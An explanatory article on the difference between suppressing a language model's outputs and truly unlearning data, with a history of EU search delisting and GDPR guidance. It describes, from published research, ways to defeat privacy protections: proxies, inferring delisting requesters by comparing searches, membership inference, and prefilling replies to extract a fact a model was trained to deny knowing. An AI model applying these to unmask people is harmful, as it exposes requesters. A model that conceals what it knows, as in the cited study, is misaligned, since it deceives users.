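# Suppressing an AI model's outputs and removing what it knows

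## What is the difference between stopping an output and removing knowledge from a model?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train these models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web, which include things that somebody later wants taken out, such as a home address, a novel still in copyright, or the recipe for a toxin. A developer who gets such a request can aim for suppression, which makes the model, or the product around it, less likely to show the material, or for removal, which brings the model to the state it would be in had it never learned from the material. The two can look identical to a user, who asks for the material and doesn't get it in either case.

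### How training turns text into weights

Suppose a woman named Nora Vance has the phone number 555-0187, which appears on three web pages: a tennis club's contact list, a newspaper notice about her lost dog, and a directory site that copied the club's list. All three pages are in a model's training data.

The model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training goes through the text a stretch at a time, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After "Nora Vance, tel.", for example, the shift makes the digits of her phone number more probable. The same weights shift again when the model is trained on a recipe or a court judgment. The model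 retains the accumulated effect of all these shifts, not a copy of the page, and each weight reflects a great many texts.

An administrator can remove Nora's number from a database by finding its row and deleting it, but a model's weights have nothing like a row. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes facts as entangled, meaning that many facts share the same weights, so an edit aimed at one can damage unrelated ones.

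A model can also store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. GPT-type models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts, and uses a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model of that size, so it can't store most of that text word for word. Nora's seven digits would fit easily. They come to about 23 bits, the capacity of six or seven weights, though nobody could point to the weights that hold them.

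Whether a model memorises Nora's number (stores it so that it can reproduce it exactly) depends a good deal on how often the number is repeated in the training data. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, mixed 100 invented customer records, each with an email address, a phone number and an account number, into a set of 1,000 maths problems and gave an existing model six rounds of further training on the mixture. The model reproduced none of the records in full when each appeared once, 77% when each appeared three times, and all of them when each appeared eight times. Those rates would not apply to Nora's number, because her three pages sit among billions of others and don't all use the same wording, but repetition would probably still make memorisation more likely.

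### What it means for a model to "know" something

In the plainest sense, a model knows a fact if it can state it, as when a user asks for Nora's number and the model gives it. But a model can also use a fact without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give advice that suited a user of one sex but to deny knowing the user's sex when asked directly. The model did both, yet the researchers could still get it to state the fact, for instance by writing the opening words of its reply and letting it continue.

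A more exact definition comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. For a given question they form every pair of one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and score each answer using information from the model. Knowledge is then a fraction:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to an answer, or from a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. On about 1,700 questions (who married whom, who wrote which book) and three openly available models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best score based on visible behaviour. The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier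 ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

To get this last result, the researchers had to supply the correct answer for the classifier to pick out, which is closer to recognition than to recall. A stranger with no idea of Nora's number would get little from such a model, though someone with access to the weights and a shortlist of candidate numbers might get more. The weights may still contain the number even if the model fails to answer a thousand times.

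### Where a developer can intervene

Where a developer makes a change does not determine what the change achieves, though people often confuse the two. Altering the weights is sometimes, but not always, more thorough than adding a filter. The example of Nora's number shows this at each point where a developer could act.

A model is one part of a chatbot system. An input filter may first check the user's question. The system then adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and may also add passages it finds by searching the web or a database. The model generates a reply from all of this, and an output filter may check the reply before the user sees it.

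With an output filter, the developer puts the phone number 555-0187 on a blocklist, and a program outside the model stops any reply that contains it, at least in that format. The model's weights have not changed, and the developer now holds another copy of the number, or a fingerprint of it, because the filter needs one to recognise the number. Facebook had the same problem when it asked users to upload their own intimate images so that it could find and take down copies.

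An *input filter* rejects the question "What is Nora Vance's phone number?" before it reaches the model. But a user who asks whom to call about the lost dog in the newspaper may still get the number.

A system prompt instruction such as "do not give out private individuals' phone numbers" makes the model less likely to produce a number, by an amount that is hard to predict, but it deletes nothing.

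*Searched database.* If the developer deletes all three pages from the index that the chatbot searches, the number is removed from that index in the everyday sense. The deletion doesn't change the model's weights or the pages themselves, which stay on the web. When search engines delist a page, they only drop the link from the results for a person's name and keep the page in the index. A chatbot whose model was never trained on Nora's number can still find it on the tennis club's page and repeat it.

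Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Afterwards, Nora's number will probably be missing from ordinary replies, but what remains in the weights is much less certain. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify the methods by intention, and they count training a model to reply "I don't know" as suppression, although it changes the weights. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning: the model stays silent under ordinary prompting, its internal trace of the material becomes weaker, or it matches a model that never trained on the material. No method in their survey reaches the third.

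A developer can also leave the weights alone and correct the model's internal activity while it runs. Zhang and colleagues did this with their invented records. Where each record had appeared three times, a strong correction cut full reproduction from 77% to 1%, but the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 61% to 22%. Where each had appeared eight times, the model still reproduced 84% of the records. Anyone who can switch the correction off gets the original model back.

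*Training data.* The developer tries to remove the three pages from the training data and trains a new model from scratch. If the developer misses the copy on the directory site, the new model still trains on Nora's number. If the developer removes all three pages, nothing in the new weights derives from them, and this is the only case in which her number is fully gone from the model. The new model has still trained on many other phone numbers and could produce hers by chance.

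People sometimes get calls because a chatbot attached their number to someone else. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reported on Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages or calls between August and October 2026 from strangers looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. The sources he could trace were mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and in one case ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) relayed a similar story about a software developer in Israel. A screenshot of the chatbot's reply does not show whether the digits came from the weights, from a page the system had just searched, or from a bad guess. A filter on Fernando's number would probably do more to stop the calls than a new model trained without it, because the filter works wherever the digits come from.

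### Five mismatches

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, bases its critique of unlearning as policy on the distinction between removal and suppression. A longer version with the same title but a different author order (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes five mismatches between what people hope for from unlearning and what the methods can do.

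Suppressing outputs is not a substitute for removing training data, because the information may still be in the weights and affect what the model produces. A filter that blocks outputs is therefore unlikely to satisfy a statute that requires deleting a training example.

Removing training data does not guarantee suppression either. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. It is also hard to decide how much related data to remove. A developer who wanted no Spiderman at all would have to decide whether to remove Halloween costumes, then other comic books, and eventually the colours red and blue.

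A model's outputs depend on the prompt as well as on what the model knows. Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and reading its outputs, but a user can put missing information into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person whose records the developer has removed while the records of similar people remain. A user types in that person's address and a few other details, and the model infers a health condition.

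A model's output also doesn't determine how people will use it. A detail about a chemical reaction may be harmless to almost everyone but still be the missing step for someone who has the rest of the recipe. No change to the model can account for what a reader already has.

The last mismatch concerns side effects. Taking out or suppressing one set of facts tends to disturb others, and developers cannot reliably predict which.

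The claim that removal fails to prevent output is very strong for characters, styles and branches of chemistry, which a model can piece together from what remains. It is much weaker for an arbitrary string. Bogen and colleagues use a deleted phone number as an example, but a model that has lost all three pages can only guess Nora's number, because nothing else in the training data implies it.

### What should "unlearning" mean?

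Cooper's group uses "unlearning" for both removal and suppression. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to restrict the term. Under their definition, a developer starts with the training data D and a precisely listed forget set F, the material the model should lose. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on D without F. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different weights, so the definition compares the whole range of models each procedure could produce and requires the distance between the two ranges to stay below a stated tolerance.

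They find that researchers use the same word for at least five other things: lowering the probability of chosen outputs, scrambling internal activity so that answers become uninformative, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to refuse, and applying filters or similar controls while the model runs. Many of these goals have no forget set. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film versions, and choosing among these is a policy decision.

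This confusion affects testing. Many benchmarks count a model as successful when it fails to answer questions about the forgotten material, so a model that refuses every question about Nora gets a perfect mark. A model retrained without her three pages meets the definition, but it might still correctly say that she plays tennis if another page mentions it, and it would then score worse.

Yoon and colleagues accept the objection that retraining a leading model just for comparison is far too expensive. They ask researchers to name a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the material, or else to call their goal something other than unlearning. To those who care only that users never see the content, they reply that this aim is legitimate and often sufficient, but that it doesn't concern what the training left in the model.

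The objection that matters most in practice is that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer because the same information appears elsewhere in the data. The reply is that it should. If Nora's request lists only the tennis club's page, a model that has correctly unlearned that page may still give out her number from the other two pages. This is consistent, but the strict definition can differ greatly from what the person making the request wants.

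They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each qualified term has a stated guarantee and a test that fits it. Qualifiers seem more likely to catch on than a ban on the word, since Ren and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues both use it broadly, as do many of the papers they review.

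## What happened when search engines were told to hide links rather than delete pages?

Since 2014, people in Europe have been able to ask search engines to delist pages about them. Delisting is probably the longest and largest trial of hiding information instead of deleting it. Its practical history is useful whether or not it is a legal precedent for AI models, because people have had years to look for ways around it.

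In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia published a notice about the forced sale of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. He paid the debts, but a decade later a Google search for his name still turned up the notice. In 2010 he asked Spain's data protection authority to have the notice removed from the newspaper's website and the links to it removed from Google's results. According to Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*, the authority rejected the request about the website but upheld the one about Google. Google went to court, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

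In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU rejected Google's argument that anyone who wants information removed should ask the publisher, who put it online and can judge whether it is lawful. The court reasoned that searching for a person's name produces a profile of them, assembled from pages that would be hard to connect without a search engine. A listing also makes the information "appreciably easier" to reach, so it may intrude on privacy more than the page does. The court added that people would get little protection if they first had to win against every publisher, because copies spread easily from site to site, some publishers are outside EU law, and others can rely on exemptions for journalism.

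A search engine operator must remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant, or excessive. This holds even if the page is accurate and lawfully published, and the person does not have to prove that the listing caused harm. The main limit is the public's interest in the information, which weighs more heavily if the person has a role in public life.

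Suppose Google agrees to delist the newspaper notice about Nora Vance's lost dog. Searches for "Nora Vance" and "Nora Vance dog" no longer bring it up. A search for the breed and the name of her street still does, and the notice stays on the newspaper's website, including the phone number. The most similar control on a chatbot is an output filter that switches on only for certain questions.

### How much Google has hidden

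By 16 February 2025 Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses, according to the *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* section of its transparency report. It had delisted 3,028,798 of these addresses and refused to delist 2,876,931, so it approved 51.3% of those it had decided. The remaining 900,000 or so were awaiting review or needed more information from the requester.

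Based on its weekly totals, Google received about 178,000 new requests to hide links in the year to February 2025, up from about 125,000 in the year to February 2019. More recently, Polskie Radio reported that Google approves about half of the requests from Poland. It also reported that companies, public institutions and politicians there are using the procedure more, though private individuals still send over 90% of the requests.

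Across Europe, private individuals account for 90.7% of the requests Google has received since January 2016, and politicians and government officials for under 2%. *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study of 3.2 million web addresses by Donnelly, Ketover and colleagues at Google, found that 1,000 requesters had generated 16% of the requests. Google lets people file on someone else's behalf, which may explain part of this concentration.

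Davidson (2015), in *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google*, reported a Guardian analysis that found nearly all delisting requests came from ordinary people trying to protect their privacy. Public argument about delisting has mostly concerned criminals and politicians who want their past hidden. Of the roughly 1.5 million web addresses in requests up to May 2016, only about 75,000, or 5%, were on news sites. The eight sites that drew the most requests were all social networks or sites that compile profiles of people.

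Hiding links instead of deleting pages has not made difficult cases easier to decide, and Google, a private company, decides them first. In one example it has published, Google delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions at the family's request, citing the lack of public interest and the time that had passed. In another, it refused a Bulgarian politician's request to hide 11 articles and blog posts from 2012 about allegedly illegal professional conduct. Google also delisted 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on an invitation to a fraternity event. Its reason was that he had been a student with no political activity at the time.

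### Switching countries

At first, people could easily get around a delisting. Google removed links only from its European versions, such as google.fr and google.es. All versions drew on the same index, so the links still appeared on google.com. Google normally redirected a visitor in Paris from google.com to the French site, but the visitor could choose to go back.

In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to apply each delisting to every version of its search engine. Google refused. It later offered to hide the link, on every version of Google, from anyone whose internet address appeared to be in the requester's country. The CNIL thought this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. By then Google had agreed to hide delisted links on google.com too, for searches made from within the EU. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *The Right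 to be Forgotten in the Media* that a European could still see the links by connecting through a proxy, a relay computer in another country.

Google challenged the fine, and France's highest administrative court asked the CJEU how far a delisting has to reach. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the CJEU accepted much of the French argument. It agreed that a link opened outside the EU can hurt a person inside it, so worldwide delisting would meet the law's aim of strong protection "in full". But many countries recognise no right to delisting, or balance privacy against access to information differently, and the EU's legislators had never stated that their own balance should apply outside the EU. The court therefore held that EU law did not require Google to delist on every version of its search engine.

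The court did require delisting across all member states as a rule. It allowed that the public's interest in a page may differ from one member state to another, and left national authorities to settle such differences among themselves. It also required Google's measures to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name or, at the very least, to seriously discourage them from doing so.

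A search engine can meet this standard even if a determined person can still reach the links through a proxy, provided that most people won't bother. The judges didn't specify how many people must be deterred, and left the French court to decide whether Google's measures were good enough. They also said that a national authority may still order worldwide delisting in a particular case after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The CNIL had not weighed the two when it demanded worldwide delisting as a general rule, and in March 2020 the French court annulled the fine.

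Google now delists from all its European results, and uses signals about the searcher's location to restrict access from the requester's country.

### What a missing link gives away

Proxies let people see links that Google had hidden from their search results, but they first had to know whom to look up. When Google delisted a page, it told the site's owner which address was affected, but not who had asked. Several British news organisations, citing transparency, responded by publishing lists of these addresses, which helped people work out some of the names. By December 2015 the BBC had published 167 addresses, the Telegraph 75, the Daily Mail 37 and the Guardian 4.

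Xue and colleagues used these 283 articles to test whether an outsider could work out who had asked for the delisting. The articles were mostly grim, with violent crime, drugs, prostitution, financial misconduct and sexual assault among the main themes. They contained 2.1 names on average, so each had only a few candidates. The test went like this:

1. Take a name from the article and search for it on Google's British site together with the article's headline.
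2. If the article comes up, that person did not ask for the delisting. A headline is so specific that the article is normally the first result.
3. If the article does not come up, that person did.

The method identified 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the 283 articles. To check this, the researchers ran the same searches on google.com, and every article missing from the British results appeared there. The other 180 articles still appeared in the British results for every name searched, most likely because the text did not name the person who had complained. Someone who read related coverage or court records could probably have identified more requesters.

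Delisting hides a link only in searches for a particular name, so comparing searches can reveal who requested it. Suppose an article reports the arrest of two men, and only the second has had it delisted. Searching for the headline with the first man's name brings up the article, but searching for it with the second man's name does not. Only the name differs, so the missing link shows that the second man asked Google to hide the article. Google kept requesters' names out of its notices to newspapers, but anyone could work them out from its search results. Similarly, when ChatGPT broke off its replies at certain people's names, users could tell which names it was blocking.

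Delisted articles are harder to find when nobody has republished them. To look for some, Xue and colleagues searched the website of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo for 37 terms related to crime and investigations, and collected 85,123 articles. Software extracted the names, which gave 259,812 pairs of an article and a name, far more than they could try. They dropped foreign news, names that appeared in more than three articles, and names with fewer than three parts (a full Spanish name usually has three or more, and is less likely to be shared). They also kept only articles containing the Spanish word for "convicted", "trial" or "fraud". This left 4,164 articles and 6,410 pairs, which they sent to Google's Spanish site one after another.

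They found two unknown delistings. Both articles came up in a search for the headline alone and vanished when the name was added.

The El Mundo experiment made only two discoveries, one for every 3,200 searches, and Google limits how fast anyone can send searches from one place. The researchers conjectured that an attacker with modest resources could get round the limit by renting a network of hijacked computers and uncover 30 to 40% of all delisted news articles in the EU. That estimate is based on the British result, 103 out of 283, or 36%. It assumes that other countries' articles name the requester about as often, and that somebody is prepared to check every article in every major newspaper. The El Mundo experiment supports the claim that the method works on unknown articles, but does little to support the 30 to 40% estimate.

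The obvious fix, hiding the article from every search whether or not it includes the name, would leave no difference to detect. It would also hide the article about the two arrested men from people searching for the crime, the town, or the man who was convicted, because the other man was acquitted. Many people would consider that censorship, and it goes well beyond what the 2014 ruling requires. An attacker who has downloaded the newspaper's archive could still notice an article that Google never lists and suspect a delisting. That is a much weaker clue, though, since pages go missing from search engines for other reasons too, and it does not single out a name.

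Worldwide delisting would not have helped either, because the attack needs only the results that Google shows to Europeans and uses google.com just as a check. Google and the CNIL were arguing about a different problem, which was that people could see the hidden links from somewhere else.

This method would be much harder to use on social networks, where most of the delisted pages are. Facebook had about 13,000 delisted URLs in May 2016, scattered among the pages of 1.65 billion users. The risk of being exposed this way was small for the typical requester, who wants a home address or an old profile hidden.

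### Did hiding things draw attention to them?

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide something makes more people look at it. Costeja is the standard example. He won the right to have links about his old debts delisted, and thousands of websites now mention those debts.

Xue and colleagues checked whether the same thing had happened to their 80 requesters after the newspapers republished the links. They used two measures of attention: how often people searched for a requester's name, according to Google Trends, and how many posts on Twitter mentioned it. For each person they averaged the daily figures over the 60 days before republication ($M_b$) and the 60 days from republication onwards ($M_a$), and then calculated a gain:

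$$G = \begin{cases} M_a / M_b & \text{if attention rose} \\ -M_b / M_a & \text{if attention fell} \end{cases}$$

A gain of 4 means four times as much attention as before, and a gain of −3 means a third as much.

Most of the requesters were too obscure to measure. Google Trends had no data for 58 of the 80. Of the 22 it covered, attention rose for 10 and fell for 12. On Twitter, where the researchers had posts about 44 people, it rose for 20 and fell for 24. The rises were larger than the falls, especially on Twitter, where the average gain among those who gained was 9.3 and the largest was 31.5, while the average among those who lost was −2.3. (These averages can't include people who had no mentions at all in one of the two periods, since their gain is infinite.)

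So there was no general Streisand effect, though a few people may have suffered one. The researchers could not rule out chance in those cases, because a handful of posts can produce a large ratio when a person is rarely mentioned. The newspapers had published only web addresses. If they had named the requesters, which they could have done using the searches described above, the effect might have been much stronger. The researchers kept the names private and told Google what they had found.

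### What delisting did achieve

Delisting made pages harder to find for someone searching a person's name, such as an employer, a landlord or a curious neighbour. Most people would have come across Costeja's debts this way, and for them the notice was effectively gone. Katsirea, a scholar of media law, describes the effect on the original text as "drastically reducing its findability". She means this as a criticism, because it hardly matters that an article is still online if nobody can find it.

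The effect of delisting varied by page. Xue and colleagues searched for each of their 80 requesters by name alone on google.com, where the links were still visible. The hidden article was among the first ten results for 37 of them and among the first twenty for 44. Those people benefited from delisting, at least against anyone who didn't think to switch to google.com. For 26 others, the article was not in the top 200. If the British site ranked pages in roughly the same order, hardly anyone searching for those names would have seen the article anyway, so hiding it changed little.

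None of this stops a person who already knows what to look for. When the researchers added the headline to the search, the articles about those 26 people appeared in the first ten results on google.com. Even so, Keith Ross, who led the study, said in NYU Tandon's *NYU Researchers Find Weak Spots in Europe's "Right to be Forgotten"* that "The Right to Be Forgotten has been largely working". The exception was news articles, where he thought activists or private investigators could undo many delistings. Nobody appears to have measured how many searchers are discouraged, which is what the 2019 standard depends on.

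### Checking Google's work

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether Google delists the right pages. According to Google's *Updating our "right to be forgotten" Transparency Report*, the company publishes the number of addresses submitted, the numbers delisted and refused, and anonymised examples. Google chooses the examples and does not publish the delisted addresses or its reasons for each decision.

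The totals are also Google's own, and the company has revised them twice. In 2017 it stopped counting spam requests, which people had submitted with automated systems. In December 2019 it found an error in its calculations and lowered its count by 65,063 addresses and 4,056 requests, according to Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. Neither revision changes the overall picture much, but nobody outside Google could have spotted the error.

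In 2015, a group of 80 internet scholars asked Google to release more data on how it was complying with the ruling. A full list of delisted pages would let anyone check Google's decisions, but it would also undo the delistings by showing people where the pages are. Xue and colleagues warned that even a more detailed account of how Google decides could help an attacker guess which articles to test.

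Regulators can see individual cases, but mostly refusals. In the early months of the scheme, when Google was approving 37% of British requests, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office had handled more than 183 complaints about Google's responses and was investigating 48 refusals, according to ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links*. People whose requests are wrongly refused have reason to complain, but when Google wrongly hides a page, the requester is happy, the public doesn't know, and only the publisher might object.

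The publisher, though, learns that a link has been hidden only because Google sends a notice, and these notices allowed British newspapers to republish the links. Xue and colleagues strongly recommended that Google stop sending the notices. That would protect the people who ask for links to be hidden, but it would also remove almost the only outside check on Google hiding too much.

In March 2020, the Swedish data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, for failing to comply fully with earlier orders to delist certain pages. In a follow-up inspection, it found that Google had interpreted one order too narrowly, leaving some addresses in the results, and had been too slow to carry out another. The authority also objected to Google notifying site owners about delistings, because an owner could then move the page to a new address, where it would show up in searches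 again. A Stockholm court later reduced the fine to 52 million kronor.

In May 2022, Spain's data protection authority fined Google €10 million for obstructing people's right to erasure and for sending their removal requests to Lumen without a legal basis. Lumen is a public database of takedown demands run from Harvard. Some of the requests included the person's name, email address and reasons for wanting the content removed, so a person who asked Google to hide something could end up with a new record of it in another database.

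The fines concern different failures. The French fine, since annulled, was about how far a delisting should reach. The Swedish authority fined Google for incomplete delisting, which it could discover only by going back to check, and the Spanish case was about what happened to the paperwork. None required the authorities to establish how often Google decides wrongly.

The newest challenge concerns how Google handles requests in general. In October 2026 a court in Milan ruled for members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, in a collective action they had brought. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, citing an Italian news agency, reports that the court found Google relied too heavily on standardised, automated replies. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reports that the court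 gave Google until 15 November to change its procedure and to give reasons when it refuses. Algopolio's president said people would now be able to present their case fully, with documents, and understand why Google had turned them down.

Google said it disagreed and would appeal, and that dedicated staff examine each case meticulously. Its transparency report also says that it manually reviews every request and briefly explains every refusal. This could be true even if requesters get stock replies, since a person may review a case carefully before sending one. But a requester who receives a stock reply can't tell whether that happened.

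### Delisted pages and AI summaries

The 2014 ruling was about lists of links. Google now puts an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model, above many of those lists. This summary could repeat what a delisted page contains without the user clicking on a link.

The evidence so far is indirect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) reported that AI Overviews seemed slower than ordinary search to drop pages that Google had removed from its index or that site owners had blocked. In one example, a page whose owner had blocked Google's crawler was missing from the web results but still appeared in the overview, with a description. These cases were not privacy delistings, but they show that, at least in late 2024, a page missing from the search results could still appear in the AI summary.

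Search Engine Land's *How AI search gives old negative content new life* makes the broader claim that outdated stories can resurface in AI answers long after they have faded from search results. It comes from people who work in reputation management and is based on their experience with clients' problems, not on a count of cases. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to take a set of known delisted pages, ask an AI search tool about the people concerned, and count how often the hidden material comes back.

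Delisted articles may still appear in AI-generated answers, because delisting applies only to searches that contain the person's name. If an AI system answers a question about John Doe by running several searches, and one is about an event he was involved in but leaves out his name, that search can return the delisted article. The system may then connect the article to him in its answer. Google could prevent this by checking the finished summary against its delisting records, but whether it does so is not public.

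A German ruling may affect who is responsible for such summaries. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers after its AI Overviews had linked them to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reported that the court treated the overview as Google's own content rather than a list of results because it contained statements that appeared in none of the linked sources. Under that reasoning, a person could object to claims about them in the summary as well as to the link beneath it. But the ruling concerned false claims, so it leaves open whether Google may summarise an accurate page that it has agreed to hide, such as the notice about Costeja.

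## Does the law require a model to forget, or only to stay silent?

The answer depends on which law applies, and sometimes on which country the weights are in. EU privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, but regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In copyright cases, a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in one model's weights, while a London court found no copies of photographs in another model's weights. California has added AI systems to its legal definition of personal information. The EU's code of practice for AI developers mostly covers their models' outputs.

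### Erasure and correction under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds any "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 entitles them to have data erased, but only on one of six grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, lists these grounds in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). For example, the controller may no longer need the data or may have used it unlawfully, or the person may have withdrawn consent. Even then, the controller can refuse for reasons such as freedom of expression, scientific research or the defence of a legal claim.

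The GDPR does not define erasure. The EDPB points to a CJEU judgment about exam scripts, in which erasing the scripts meant destroying them. In a 2025 survey by 32 authorities, 764 organisations described how they handle erasure requests. Some had only masked part of the data or replaced a name with a code, which the EDPB does not count as deletion. By that standard, a filter that keeps Nora Vance's phone number out of a chatbot's replies does not erase the number if the weights contain it.

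The EDPB is more lenient about backups. It accepts that altering a backup can be unwise, but an organisation that leaves one unaltered should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again whenever it restores the data. A developer could make a similar argument for leaving a model unchanged until its next training run. The comparison is imperfect, because a backup normally sits unused, while a chatbot uses its weights for every reply.

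### Do the weights contain personal data?

Article 17 applies to the weights only if they contain personal data. The EDPB (2024) took up this question in its Opinion 28/2024, at the request of the Irish regulator. A model designed to provide data about the people it was trained on, such as one that mimics a particular person's voice, always contains personal data. With other models trained on personal data, regulators have to decide case by case. They can treat such a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

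- someone extracts the person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB permits only an "insignificant" likelihood, and regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

An output filter can lower the chance of getting Nora's number through a query, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from running the model without the filter. The EDPB acknowledges this limit and tells regulators to also consider direct access to the model. Regulators may demand less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A developer that can't document its claim that a model is anonymous may be in breach for that reason alone.

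Many developers justify training on personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB says an output filter can count in the developer's favour here, and so can "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". It doesn't distinguish between removal and suppression for this purpose. If the training was unlawful, however, a regulator can order the developer to erase part of the training data. Where that is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase all of the data or the model itself, if the order would be proportionate.

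A few months before that opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each fragment is to follow others. In the commissioner's view, the link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in German and carries no information about Mia. The CJEU has treated strings such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but unlike word fragments, those exist to identify one particular thing or person.

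The commissioner also doubted that extraction attacks prove anything in law, because under European case law only lawful means of identification that take reasonable effort count. The attacks require expertise, a large number of queries and access to the training data to check the results, and they may be illegal in Germany.

The argument about fragments is weak. An ordinary text file also stores Nora's number as a row of codes that occur in millions of other files, and nobody doubts that the file contains her number. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on the model and on the attacks available at the time. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't already know the answer, whereas Nora can recognise her own number without the training data.

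If Hamburg is right, Nora's rights cover only a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and a filter could give her everything she is entitled to. If the EDPB is right, she still has a claim over the weights after a filter is added, though the developer may have good grounds for refusing it. The EDPB expects national regulators to take the "utmost account" of its opinion.

### What the French regulator tells developers to do

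The most practical instructions come from the CNIL, the French authority that fought Google over worldwide delisting. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) follows the EDPB's opinion and assumes that large language models trained on public sources generally do contain personal data. Nora's request would go like this:

1. The developer tells her whether it is treating her request as one about the training data, the model or both.
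2. It looks for her data. She can help by supplying the addresses of the three web pages, or prompts that make the model produce her number. The developer should also have its own set of test prompts, and should check whether the number came from the model or from a web search or database attached to it.
3. If it still has the training data, it deletes her number there and retrains the model. The CNIL considers this the most effective remedy. A developer can save up requests and deal with them in one periodic retraining. It normally has a month to respond, or up to three in complex cases, and can use a filter to cover the wait.
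4. If retraining would be disproportionate, for now or for good, the developer can filter the system's outputs instead, provided it demonstrates that the filter is effective and robust.
5. The filter should preferably apply a general rule, such as detecting and masking personal data in any reply, and not a list of people who have objected.

Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on how sensitive the data is, how much harm its disclosure would do, and what retraining would cost. In one of the CNIL's two examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, an insurance model reveals the settlement of a man's claim when users ask certain questions. The developer must in principle offer him a solution, even though he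 had not objected to being in the training data. Few individual requests could justify retraining a leading model, so developers will probably respond to most successful requests by adding a filter.

The CNIL's condition is that a filter be "robust", meaning that people cannot circumvent it. This is stricter than the CJEU's 2019 standard for delisting, which a search engine can meet by seriously discouraging people from reaching a link. Perhaps no filter meets the CNIL's standard if it is taken literally, so a regulator would presumably have to accept a filter that withstands reasonable attempts to circumvent it.

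The CNIL warns against a blocklist because it can reveal who objected, as the gaps in Google's results did. It is specifically concerned about membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A developer that uses a blocklist should keep it secure and check whether it makes such attacks easier.

A general rule avoids this problem because it treats Nora like everyone else. But a rule that masks every phone number also hides the tennis club's. A general rule also doesn't help when a model makes a false statement in ordinary words, which have no set format for a program to detect.

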